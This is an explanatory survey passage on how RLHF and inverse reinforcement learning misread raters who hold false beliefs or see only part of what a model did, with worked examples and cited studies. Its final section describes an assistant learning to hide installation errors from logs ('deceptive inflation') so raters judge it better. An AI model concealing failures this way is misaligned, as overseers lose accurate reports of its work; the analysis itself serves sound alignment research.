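# Modelling What Raters Know and Believe When Language Models Are Trained on Their Feedback

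## How feedback training interprets a rater's choice

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. A rater looks at two answers to the same question and picks the better one. After many thousands of such picks, an algorithm adjusts the system to produce more of the kind of answer that people pick. Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats the method as one component of post-training, the stages that turn a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. Another component rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. RLHF covers qualities that nobody knows how to write a test for, so people have to judge them.

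The rater is the person or AI system that judges a model's outputs. Papers also use the terms "annotator", "labeler" and "evaluator". Raters can think a program is right when it fails, or that a medical claim is wrong when it is true. The standard method doesn't account for these mistakes. It treats a choice between two outputs as evidence of how good they are, when it is really evidence of how good they seemed to the rater. Between 2023 and 2026, several groups of researchers proposed learning methods that account for what the rater saw, believed or knew. Others have tried to give raters the knowledge they lack.

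### Comparisons, reward model, policy

RLHF in its present form goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and said which they preferred, typically taking three to five seconds to answer. About an hour of such comparisons taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to specify in code.

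In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. They first fine-tuned the model on answers that contractors had written, then carried out the three steps that matter here.

1. Comparisons. For each prompt, contractors ranked between four and nine outputs of the model. A ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairwise comparisons.
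2. The reward model. The team trained a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the score. Training pushes the score of the preferred answer above the score of the other.
3. Policy optimisation. The policy is the model in training, seen as a rule for choosing outputs. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to write answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point.

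It worked well. Raters preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

No rater takes part in the third step. The policy trains against the reward model alone, so if the reward model misinterprets the raters' choices, training optimizes the policy for the wrong target. Teams can collect new comparisons on the improved policy, but these do not help if the method misinterprets them in the same way.

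### The Bradley–Terry formula

To get from choices to scores, a learning method needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(A over B) = σ(β(r(A) − r(B)))

Here P(A over B) is the probability that the rater picks answer A over answer B, and r(A) and r(B) are the values of the two answers to the rater. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability, so 0 becomes 50%, 1 becomes 73% and 3 becomes 95%. The positive number β sets how strongly the rater's choices depend on value. When β is near zero, the rater chooses almost at random, and when β is large, the rater almost always picks the answer with the higher value. Christiano and colleagues compare the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

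Training uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from choices. If raters pick A 73% of the time, the logarithm of the odds is about 1, so β(r(A) − r(B)) must also be about 1. Only the difference between scores matters, since adding ten points to every score changes no prediction. Choices also cannot separate β from the scale of the scores, because doubling every r and halving β leaves each probability unchanged. Most implementations therefore omit β, which is equivalent to setting it to 1.

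A trajectory is the full record of what a policy did and what happened, and its return is its total worth under the rater's own values. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates a theorem about returns from earlier work by Skalse and colleagues. If raters see whole trajectories and choose according to the formula, unlimited comparisons determine every return up to one shared constant, which is enough to determine the best policy. This guarantee depends on the rater having the right trajectory in mind.

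Training without a reward model still relies on the same assumption. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a popular method that trains the policy directly on the comparisons. It uses a known result about the policy that best trades reward against closeness to the starting model. That policy gives each answer its old probability multiplied by an exponential function of its reward, then rescaled. Rearranging this formula gives an answer's reward as a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is the same for two answers to the same prompt, so it cancels in a comparison and leaves the Bradley–Terry formula with the policy's own probabilities in place of scores. The method also has a β, but there it sets how tightly training holds the policy to its starting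 point and has nothing to do with the rater. A choice based on a mistake therefore affects the policy directly, without first passing through a reward model.

### Value, belief and error

Three things could explain why a rater picks A over B. The rater may value what A offers more, such as its shorter length. The rater may believe that B contains a falsehood. Or the choice may be a random error, such as a slip of the mouse or a tired guess. The Bradley–Terry model represents value through r and error through β, but it does not represent belief.

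*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) starts from a well-known 2017 case that shows why the omission matters. Raters watched video of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but looked as though it was holding it, and the raters approved. They wanted the ball grasped and clicked the button they meant to click, but they falsely believed the hand was holding the ball. As a result, training rewarded the hand for hovering between the camera and the ball.

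Random errors do little harm when there is enough data, because they move every choice a little towards 50–50 and never make the worse answer the favourite. Christiano and colleagues allowed for them by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, since people sometimes slip even when the better option is obvious. This assumption lowers a 73% preference to 71%. A false belief, by contrast, pushes choices in one direction, so if many raters share it, more data only makes the reward model more confident in the wrong answer.

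Real rating data are messier than this three-way split. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where one person had scored the same exchange more than once. One rater gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" a score of 10, then 50, then 100. The team examined 44 repeated ratings that differed by at least 15 points out of 100 and judged that in 25 of them the rater had no real preference. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful various requests were, the less consistent raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Ratings that a standard method would treat as noise can therefore lean in one direction, although the study leaves open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

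One of Ghafouri and colleagues' examples could be a matter of belief. A rater scored a request to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms at 100 for harm, and scored a reworded version, about manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown, at 0. The researchers class this as a preference made up on the spot and influenced by the wording. But a rater who did not realise that the second request describes the same sabotage would give the same two scores, so the ratings alone are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

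Agreement between raters does not settle the question either, because people who share a misconception can also agree. The contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues considered quite high. Differing values, differing beliefs or carelessness could each explain the disagreements.

### One choice, read four ways

A small invented example makes the problem exact. A user asks a question, and the policy offers two answers. Answer A is a safe non-answer along the lines of "opinions differ", worth 0 to the rater. Answer B makes an unfamiliar claim, worth +v if the claim is true and −v if it is false. The rater cannot check the claim and gives it a 25% chance of being true. To this rater, B's expected value is

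0.25 × v + 0.75 × (−v) = −0.5v

This example assumes that the rater follows the Bradley–Terry formula, but with expected value in place of actual value. Lang and colleagues make the same substitution for raters who see only part of what a policy did. With v = 2 and β = 1, the rater expects B to be worth −1, and so picks A with probability σ(0 − (−1)) = σ(1), or about 73% of the time.

If the claim is true, B is worth 2, and a rater who knew this would pick it 88% of the time. But raters who doubt the claim pick A in 73% of comparisons, so the standard learner scores B one point below A, and the policy trained on that score learns to say that opinions differ. More comparisons from raters with the same doubts would make the score more precise without correcting it.

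The opposite mistake is also possible. If the rater is 75% confident in a claim that is false, B seems worth +1 when it is really worth −2. The standard learner then scores B one point above A, and the policy learns to make the false claim. A model trained this way gets better at sounding right to people who cannot check its claims.

A learner that knows about the 25% infers B's expected value from the same 73%, which gives −0.5v = −1, so v = 2. This is correct, and it is more useful than a score for B because it measures how much this rater cares about truth. The learner can combine it with better information about whether the claim is true.

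The recovery depends on having the right figure. If the rater's real confidence is p and the learner assumes q, the choices reveal (2p − 1)v and the learner divides by (2q − 1). With p at 25% and v at 2, the results are these:

| Confidence the learner assumes | Value of v it infers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.25 |
| 25% (correct) | 2 |
| 40% | 5 |
| 50% | none fits |
| 60% | −5 |
| 75% | −2 |

An assumption of 10% or 40% gives v the wrong size but the right sign, while an assumption of 60% flips the sign. A v of −5 describes someone who loses five points from hearing a truth and gains five from hearing a falsehood, so the learner has inferred that the rater dislikes truth. This is arguably worse than the standard learner's error, which was to undervalue one answer, because this learner would apply its mistaken view of what the rater wants to every claim the rater judges.

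In the last case, the learner cannot recover v even if all its assumptions are correct. If the rater's real confidence is 50%, B's expected value is zero whatever v is, so the rater picks each answer half the time whether v is 2 or 200. Even a learner that knows the rater's confidence is 50% can infer nothing about v from unlimited data of this kind, which means v is not identifiable. The standard learner scores the two answers as equally good.

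In this example, the learner cannot also work out the rater's confidence from the choices, because they depend only on the product (2p − 1)v. A doubtful rater who values truth (p = 25%, v = 2) behaves exactly like a trusting one who prefers falsehood (p = 75%, v = −2). Information about the belief must come from another source. Researchers had already met this difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from how they act.

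### Where belief can enter

The rater in the example has one belief about one claim. In practice, a false or missing belief can affect a rater's choice at five points, and the proposals differ mainly in which of these points they model.

- What the rater saw. An assistant installing software can hide an error message, and the rater who reads a clean log has to guess whether anything went wrong. Lang and colleagues replace the value of what happened with its average over everything that the rater thinks might have happened.
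- Which features the rater thinks are present. Someone can read every line of a mathematical proof and still not know whether it is correct. Lang and Forré describe a belief as a list of features, such as correctness, with the strength that the rater attributes to each.
- What the rater expects to happen next. A chess player likes a position for what it should lead to. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, add the rater's own forecast to the value of what has happened so far, and the forecast may be wrong. The forecast can also concern the AI system's skill: in an experiment by Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, changing what people believed about a system's abilities changed which behaviour they preferred.
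- How closely the rater looked. A split near 50–50 may mean that two answers are equally good, or that they differ greatly in a way that takes effort to notice. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives each comparison its own β, called an attention multiplier, which says how strongly a real difference in value shows up in the choice.
- How much this rater knows. An expert's choice deserves more weight than a guess. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) lets the rater's β vary with context and expertise and fits it together with the reward. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates a reliability for each rater alongside the true preference that the conflicting labels are supposed to reflect.

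## Earlier methods for learning goals from people with false beliefs

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or action, and searches for behaviour that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts instead with the actions of a person, called the demonstrator, and searches for a reward function that would explain them.

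Most IRL methods assume that the demonstrator is noisily rational, meaning that better actions are more likely but not certain:

P(action a in state s) ∝ e^(Q(s, a))

A state is a situation the person can be in, and Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a in state s. With only two actions, this is the Bradley–Terry model with Q in place of r. Q depends on the dynamics, the rules that determine which state follows an action. Standard IRL computes Q from the real dynamics, but people choose according to what they believe the dynamics are.

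*Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of people who avoid a safe shortcut because they think it is dangerous. A learner that assumes they know the shortcut is safe can explain the detour only as noise or as a preference for long routes. If they take the detour every time, noise becomes a poor explanation, so the learner infers that they prefer long routes.

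Researchers had mostly assumed that feedback depends on such beliefs, so Shaheen and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 211 people, most of them students. Participants planned routes for an elf across a grid with holes in it. Half read that the ground was stable, and half read that it was slippery near the holes. They never saw the elf move, so they could not learn from watching it slip. Participants then compared pairs of routes, corrected routes by dragging points, and placed obstacles to make the elf replan. In all three tasks, people who thought the edges of the holes were dangerous favoured routes that suited slippery ground, although everyone had the same goal. The change in perceived danger shifted feedback by 0.59 standard deviations on maps that showed dry grass and 0.33 on maps that showed ice. The instructions also had effects of 0.48 on the grass maps and 0.66 on the ice maps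 that perceived danger did not explain. Some participants may have taken the warning as a hint about which answer the researchers wanted.

### Inferring beliefs and desires together

The idea of modelling a person's beliefs comes from cognitive science. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005), Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum proposed that people make sense of others' actions using a model of how a rational agent acts on a goal. The observer works backwards through this model to infer the goal from the actions. In *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009), they described the principle behind this inference as an expectation that agents plan approximately rationally, given their beliefs about the world. Because an agent's plan depends on its beliefs, an observer can infer those beliefs as well as the goal.

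Inverse planning has three steps. The researcher writes a model that gives the probability of each action for every combination of goal and belief, then assigns each combination a prior probability, and finally updates these with Bayes' rule after seeing what the person does:

P(goal, belief | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal, belief) × P(goal, belief)

Suppose an observer sees a walker pass an open café and head for a noodle shop that is closed. The walker may prefer noodles or the café, and may believe that the noodle shop is open or closed. The observer starts by giving each of these four combinations a probability of 25%. A walker who prefers noodles and thinks the shop is open heads there 90% of the time, while the other three types of walker do so 5% of the time. After seeing the walk, the observer gives the first combination a probability of 0.9/(0.9 + 3 × 0.05), or 86%. An observer who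 assumes that the walker knows the shop is closed considers only two combinations. Both types of walker head for the shop 5% of the time, so this observer learns nothing about the walker's tastes.

Some actions remain ambiguous. If the walker goes into the café instead, the probability that they prefer the café rises only from 50% to 64%, because someone who prefers noodles but knows that the shop is closed would do the same.

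In 2011 Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum modelled human judgments as joint inference of beliefs and desires. Shaheen and colleagues summarise the result as showing that people tend to interpret an inefficient action as a sensible plan based on a mistaken belief rather than as a random error.

### Ignorance and temptation

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, used inverse planning to learn preferences from choices. Their examples are set on a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. Alice sets off along the shortest path to the café, passes a donut store and goes in. This makes sense if she wanted to eat at the café and gave in to temptation on the way. If she had wanted donuts all along, she would probably have gone to the other branch, which was closer to where she started. Beth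 has similar tastes but foresees the temptation, so she reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the store.

The model describes a person by five things: how much they value each restaurant, what they believe about the world, whether they are prone to temptation and foresee it, how strongly they discount the future, and how noisy their choices are. A reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k is the strength of discounting, so a nearby donut is unusually attractive. The person chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(α × expected utility), where α sets the noise and the expectation uses the person's own beliefs. The program tries a grid of values for all five and computes how well each combination explains the observed path.

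If the noodle shop on Beth's route is closed, another possible explanation for her detour is that she wanted noodles, found the shop closed and settled for the café. If the model assumes she strongly believed the shop was open, it explains her path best by giving noodles a high value. But if it assumes she thought the shop was closed, every value for noodles explains her path equally well. As with the 50% rater in the earlier example, her belief would then make her choice uninformative about what she values.

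Nobody knew the true preferences of these invented people, so Evans and colleagues compared their model with human judgment. They asked 71 people to explain one of the two walks without telling them what the walker knew. The three most common kinds of explanation were also the model's top three, and in both cases preferences and false beliefs ranked above temptation. In another test, 50 people saw someone choose the donut store twice and the café once. The model gave a 59% probability that this person preferred the café, and 54% of participants thought the person did. A model that left out temptation inferred that the person preferred donuts.

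The margin of error is seven points, so 54% could easily be an even split. The result is good evidence that people do more than count choices, but weak evidence that they saw a preference for the café. Agreement with human judges also doesn't show that the inferred preference is correct, and Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard of comparison as a priority.

### Learning the mistaken dynamics first

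A person can know where everything is and still be wrong about what their actions do. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) addressed this kind of mistake in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* by learning the person's beliefs before inferring rewards.

1. The person performs several tasks whose goals the researchers already know.
2. An algorithm searches for dynamics under which the person's actions would have been nearly optimal. It requires Q(s, a) to equal the expected reward of the next step plus the discounted value of the state that follows, with both expectations computed from the believed dynamics.
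3. On new tasks with unknown goals, IRL uses these believed dynamics in place of the real ones.

The algorithm needs more than one known task, with different targets. With only one target, it can explain any action by supposing that the person believes every button leads straight there. The same belief has to explain their behaviour on all the tasks, so tasks with other targets rule out that explanation.

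Reddy and colleagues tested how well their two-stage method recovered rewards from a simulated user in a 7 × 7 grid. The user had the buttons mixed up, so pressing "left" might move them down. Standard IRL, which assumed the user understood the buttons, failed to recover the reward. The same IRL algorithm recovered it accurately when it used the learned dynamics. A rival method that estimated rewards and beliefs at the same time, with no known goals, did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method.

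They also studied 12 people playing *Lunar Lander*, a video game about landing a spacecraft. Players crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity. The algorithm found that their actions would have been closer to optimal if the game ran more slowly. The researchers then built an assistant that inferred what each player expected a button press to do and chose the action that would come closest to having that effect in the real game. With the assistant, players landed successfully far more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

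This shows that the learned dynamics were useful, but not that the players believed them. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people who know the real dynamics may still plan with simpler ones because the real ones are too hard to think through. The experiment with people also didn't test reward inference, which was shown to work only in simulation.

### Ratings instead of actions

In *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, Gong and Zhang (2020) inferred rewards and beliefs together from ratings. The rater takes no part in the task, as in RLHF, but scores a robot's actions instead of comparing pairs of text answers. Gong and Zhang published their model of raters' false beliefs four years before Lang and colleagues published one for RLHF. Marklund and Van Roy cite the paper in their 2024 proposal, along with work by Evans, Reddy and their colleagues.

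Gong and Zhang give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that gets stuck on hardwood floors, so it cleans every room except the living room, which has a hardwood floor. An owner who doesn't know about the limitation gives it a low rating, and a standard learner infers that the owner dislikes this behaviour, even though it was the best available.

Their method assumes that raters imagine what they would have the robot do, given their own values and their beliefs about how it works, and then score how closely the robot matched this:

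predicted rating = top rating × (π(a₁|s₁) × … × π(aₙ|sₙ))^(1/n)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the rater's imagined policy takes action a in state s. If the robot takes three steps that have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 under this policy, the predicted rating is about 43% of the maximum. A single unexpected step therefore lowers the predicted rating a lot. The algorithm adjusts its estimates of both the reward and the believed dynamics to fit the ratings.

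In one simulation on a 7 × 7 grid, raters believed that the robot's "up" and "down" commands were swapped. The distance between the inferred and true rewards was 12.2 with the full method, which modelled the raters' beliefs. When the same algorithm assumed that those beliefs were correct, it got the raters' preferences backwards, and the distance was 26.7.

Gong and Zhang then asked people online to rate a robot that fetched coffee in the rain. An umbrella kept the robot dry but could make it spill the coffee. Some participants saw a humanoid robot and others a wheeled one, with 12 usable responses in each group. The researchers had made the humanoid less likely to spill, but participants expected it to spill more. They also said they cared more about the humanoid getting wet. The full method correctly inferred this difference in concern from the ratings, while the version that assumed participants'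 beliefs were correct inferred the opposite. The groups were small, and the test checked only the direction of the difference between them, not whether the method recovered each person's values.

The grid example also shows why joint inference is difficult. A rater who wants the robot at the top and thinks the commands are swapped will give much the same ratings as one who wants it at the bottom and understands the commands. Gong and Zhang acknowledge that the solution is not unique and that learning beliefs as well as goals makes the ambiguity worse. They use assumptions about the likely form of the answer to choose between explanations.

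### Why behaviour alone is not enough

The methods so far assume a particular link between what people want and what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann asked what a learner could infer without that assumption in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They call the link a planner, a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. A planner and a reward function together explain someone's behaviour if the planner returns that behaviour when given that reward function.

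Their first result is that even complete knowledge of a person's behaviour rules out no reward function, so observing the person in more situations doesn't solve the problem. The short proof pairs an arbitrary reward function with a planner that ignores rewards and always returns the observed behaviour. This pair explains everything the person does.

Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour can favour absurd explanations. Someone who eats cake every evening might want nothing and act from a fixed habit, might want to do exactly what they do at each moment and do it perfectly, or might hate everything they do and reliably choose what they want least. Each of these explanations takes little more information to write down than the behaviour itself. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much simpler than these. A realistic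 account, with lasting desires and particular biases, takes more information. It is also about as complex as an account in which every desire is reversed and the person pursues the opposite of what they want.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Their argument about simplicity is only partly formal, since it depends on choosing a reasonable programming language. They conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions, their term for assumptions about what people want or how they plan. Observation cannot supply these. People often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, which suggests that they share some of these assumptions.

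Gong and Zhang reply that the proof works only if the planner is unrestricted. Once a method fixes how values and beliefs produce a rating, an arbitrary reward function can no longer be made to fit the ratings by choosing a suitable planner. They are right about the proof, but fixing the planner still leaves some ambiguity. In the earlier example, the rater followed a known choice formula, but the learner could not tell a doubtful rater who valued truth from a trusting one who preferred falsehood.

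### Learning the biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how few assumptions a learner needs. They trained a neural network to imitate the demonstrator's planning, assuming that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. In one version, they first trained the network on tasks with known rewards. In another, they first trained it to plan optimally, then adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together.

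The demonstrators were simulated agents on 14 × 14 grids. One was optimal, five had biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence about where a move would lead, and the other six were noisy versions of these. The researchers measured how much of the maximum reward an agent could earn by acting on the inferred reward function.

| How the learner models the demonstrator | Average share of maximum reward |
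|---|---|
| Assumes optimal planning | 67.0% |
| Assumes noisily rational planning | 79.7% |
| Learns planning from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learns planning, starting from optimal | 86.4% |
| Learns planning without that starting point | 2.6% |

The learner in the last row predicted demonstrators' behaviour best. With the optimal demonstrator, it predicted 72% of moves on new grids, compared with 64% for the learner that started from optimal planning. Its explanation fitted the behaviour well but was almost worthless as an account of what the demonstrator wanted, which is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann described.

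Learning the planner also reduced performance, because the network only approximates planning. For the optimal demonstrator, an exact planner recovered 98.1% of the maximum reward, and the network trained on known rewards recovered 86.9%. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from approximation far outweighs the benefit of learning biases, but their full results are more mixed. The exact planner, which assumed optimal behaviour, did better than the network when that assumption was roughly right and much worse when it was wrong. It averaged only 71.9% across all 12 demonstrators, and recovered 8.7% for one whose only departure from optimal behaviour was noise.

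### How wrong the model can be

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that some irrational behaviour reveals more about rewards than rational behaviour does, if the learner models it correctly. In the three domains they studied, irrational agents changed their behaviour more than rational agents did when the reward changed.

No model of a person will be exactly right. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies how errors in the model affect the inferred reward. Its first theorem shows that, when actions are continuous, a person's behaviour can differ from the assumed model by an arbitrarily small amount and still lead the learner to a very wrong reward. The proof constructs a person who deviates from the model at exactly the actions in the dataset, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

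Their second theorem gives a limit on the damage:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the human model

The error in the human model is the average difference, measured by KL divergence, between the person's real action probabilities and those the model assumes. The number c describes how sharply the data favour one reward over nearby alternatives. The theorem requires c to be above zero for both the real person and the model, a condition called strong log-concavity.

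This helps explain the earlier table of assumed confidence levels. In that example, c shrinks in proportion to (2q − 1)², where q is the confidence the learner assumes. As q approaches 50%, c approaches zero and the theorem allows very large errors.

For false beliefs about dynamics, Hong and colleagues also show that the error in the human model is at most proportional to the error in the assumed dynamics. The multiplier contains 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the weight of the next step's reward relative to the current one. This factor is 100 when γ is 0.9 and 10,000 when γ is 0.99. The actual error may be smaller, but the bound guarantees little for tasks in which people plan far ahead.

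The experiments were more encouraging. In grid worlds and *Lunar Lander*, small errors in the human model led to small errors in the inferred reward. The researchers also trained a policy to imitate ten human players and used it to build a series of increasingly accurate human models, and the inferred reward improved as the models did. But the unknown reward in *Lunar Lander* was a single number, the position of the landing pad. The analysis also assumes that the data would identify the reward if the human model were correct, so it doesn't address cases where the reward remains ambiguous even with a correct model.

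### The assumptions behind the methods

Four assumptions made this work possible, though not every method needed all of them.

| Method | Possible mistakes | Choice given the belief | Tasks with known goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | Which restaurants are open | Noisily rational, with possible temptation | Not required |
| Reddy and colleagues | What actions do | Noisily rational | Required in practice |
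| Gong and Zhang | What the robot's actions do | Ratings compare the robot with a noisily rational plan | Not required |
| Shah and colleagues | Planning biases, including misjudged probabilities | Learned, but consistent across tasks | Required in one version |

All four methods assume a known state space, meaning that the researchers could describe every situation that might arise. They also knew the real dynamics or could learn them separately. They needed this knowledge to describe a false belief, because it had to be a variation on the truth in the same terms. Gong and Zhang also supplied a fixed list of features that the rater might care about. There is no obvious way to list the states of a legal argument or a long computer program, as there is for a grid.

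These methods usually considered only a small family of possible beliefs. In Evans and colleagues' examples, the uncertainty was about whether particular restaurants were open. Reddy and colleagues used at most seven parameters to describe beliefs in their continuous tasks, and said that using more would require better ways of ruling out false solutions. For *Lunar Lander*, they drew 100 random settings of the game's physics and let the algorithm weight them. Gong and Zhang allowed much more freedom by using a separate belief about each action in each state. On their grid, this required 196 probability distributions, which was manageable only because there were 49 squares and four actions.

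The assumption that people plan near-rationally connects their beliefs to their behaviour. If people act sensibly on what they believe, an odd action is evidence of an odd belief. Evans and colleagues relaxed this assumption by adding temptation, but they had to specify how temptation works. Shah and colleagues' learner depended heavily on starting from optimal planning when it had no known rewards, and its performance fell from 86.4% to 2.6% without that start.

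Reddy and colleagues found that learning people's beliefs was usually too difficult without tasks whose goals were already known. Such tasks made less difference for Shah and colleagues, whose learner did almost as well by starting from a model of optimal planning. Evans and colleagues, and Gong and Zhang, instead relied on prior assumptions about which values and beliefs were likely. For people who rate language models, the nearest equivalent to a task with a known goal is a calibration question. The researchers already know the right answer, so they can see what the rater gets wrong.

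## Raters who see only part of what the model did

Gong and Zhang's raters knew what the robot had done but misunderstood how it worked. Someone who rates an AI assistant may understand the task but not see everything the assistant did. ChatGPT can read web pages that its user never opens, and the user still clicks thumbs up or thumbs down. Coding assistants run commands in the background and leave a log. Lang and colleagues worked out what RLHF learns from such raters, and asked how much a learner could recover if it were given the raters' beliefs about what they didn't see.

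### The belief matrix

An observation is the part of a trajectory that the rater sees, and O(τ) is the observation that trajectory τ produces. Two trajectories can produce the same observation, so the rater has to guess which one happened. B(τ | o) is the probability that the rater assigns to trajectory τ after seeing observation o.

In the paper's main example, an assistant has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's toolkit for running calculations on graphics cards. The assistant can discard a command's error messages by adding `2>/dev/null` to it. The rater reads only the log. If the log shows that the driver installation succeeded but contains nothing about CUDA, either the assistant stopped after the drivers, or it tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the error.

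The belief matrix B has a row for each observation and a column for each trajectory. A rater who thinks there is a 30% chance of a hidden failure has 0.3 in one column of the drivers-only row, 0.7 in the column for stopping, and zeros in the rest. Every row adds up to 1. If G lists the true return of every trajectory, the product B·G lists the return that the rater expects after each observation. Lang and colleagues put this into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of the true return:

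P(o over o′) = σ(β((B·G)(o) − (B·G)(o′)))

The main results hold whether a rater's beliefs come from careful Bayesian reasoning about what assistants tend to do or from prejudice.

Some other work on RLHF uses "belief" differently. In Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, a belief is the learning system's estimate of hidden states, which it updates as new observations arrive. They study how errors in that estimate distort the learned reward, and do not model what the rater takes to be true.

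### Training for appearances

The standard learner treats the differences in value that it infers from choices as differences between true returns, when they are really differences between expected returns. With unlimited comparisons, and apart from a shared constant, it therefore gives each trajectory the score

G_obs(τ) = (B·G)(O(τ))

This is the trajectory's apparent return, the return the rater expects it to have after seeing the visible part. Policy optimisation then maximises J_obs, the average apparent return of the policy's trajectories, when it should maximise J, their average true return.

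The derivation assumes deterministic observations, so that a given trajectory always looks the same. The result also applies to direct preference optimisation.

The two averages would agree if the rater knew exactly which policy produced the trajectories, understood the environment and reasoned perfectly. Such a rater could still misjudge individual trajectories, but the mistakes would cancel out. Lang and colleagues consider this case unrealistic. In their main analysis, the rater's beliefs stay fixed while training changes the policy. Training can therefore move the policy towards trajectories that the rater wrongly thinks are rare.

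### When hiding an error pays

The CUDA example attaches numbers to each outcome. Installing the drivers is worth 1 and installing CUDA adds 10. A failed attempt at CUDA costs 5, and hiding the failure costs a further r, which measures how much the rater dislikes hidden errors. Let p_H be the rater's suspicion, the probability of a hidden failure when the log shows only the drivers. The apparent return of that log is

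(1 − p_H) × 1 + p_H × (−4 − r) = 1 − p_H(5 + r)

A log with a visible CUDA error has a return of −4, so after a failure the clean log looks better whenever p_H is below 5/(5 + r).

If r is 1, this threshold is 83%. A rater who sees a clean log and thinks there is an 80% chance that the assistant is hiding a failure will still, on average, prefer that log to one with an error message, because a hidden failure is only slightly worse than an admitted one and there is some chance that nothing failed. If r is 5, the threshold drops to 50%.

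The paper's formulas give the following values when r is 1. The last two columns show how good each policy looks to raters with different levels of suspicion.

| Chance that CUDA installs | Policy | True value | Apparent value, 50% suspicion | Apparent value, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| 50% | Try CUDA, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 50% | Try CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
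| 10% | Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| 10% | Try CUDA, show errors | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 10% | Try CUDA, hide errors | −3.4 | −0.7 | −2.9 |

When CUDA has a 50% chance of installing, the assistant should try to install it and show any errors. Raters with 90% suspicion train it to do this, but raters with 50% suspicion train it to hide errors.

When the chance of success is only 10%, the assistant should stop after the drivers. Raters with 50% suspicion again train it to hide errors. Raters with 90% suspicion train it to attempt an installation that will probably fail. If it stopped, they would see a clean log and assume it had hidden an error, but a visible failure proves to them that it isn't hiding one.

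No level of suspicion among raters fixes the second case. An assistant that tries to install CUDA and hides any errors leaves the same log as one that stops, unless the installation succeeds, in which case its log looks much better. On average, hiding errors therefore looks better than stopping, however suspicious the raters are. Telling raters to be more suspicious can also cause a new mistake while preventing another.

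Lang and colleagues checked the threshold by running standard RLHF with a simulated rater and a 50% chance of installation, varying r and the rater's suspicion. The learned policy switched from hiding errors to showing them exactly where the formula predicts.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

These two kinds of failure have formal definitions. A trajectory's overestimation error is the amount by which its apparent return exceeds its true return, or zero if it doesn't. Its underestimation error is the amount by which its true return exceeds its apparent return, or zero if it doesn't. A policy's two errors, written Ē⁺ and Ē⁻, are the averages of these over the trajectories it produces. The definitions compare a policy with a reference policy, here the one that is truly best.

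- Deceptive inflation: the policy has a higher overestimation error than the reference and looks better to the rater.
- Overjustification: the policy has a lower underestimation error than the reference and is truly worse.

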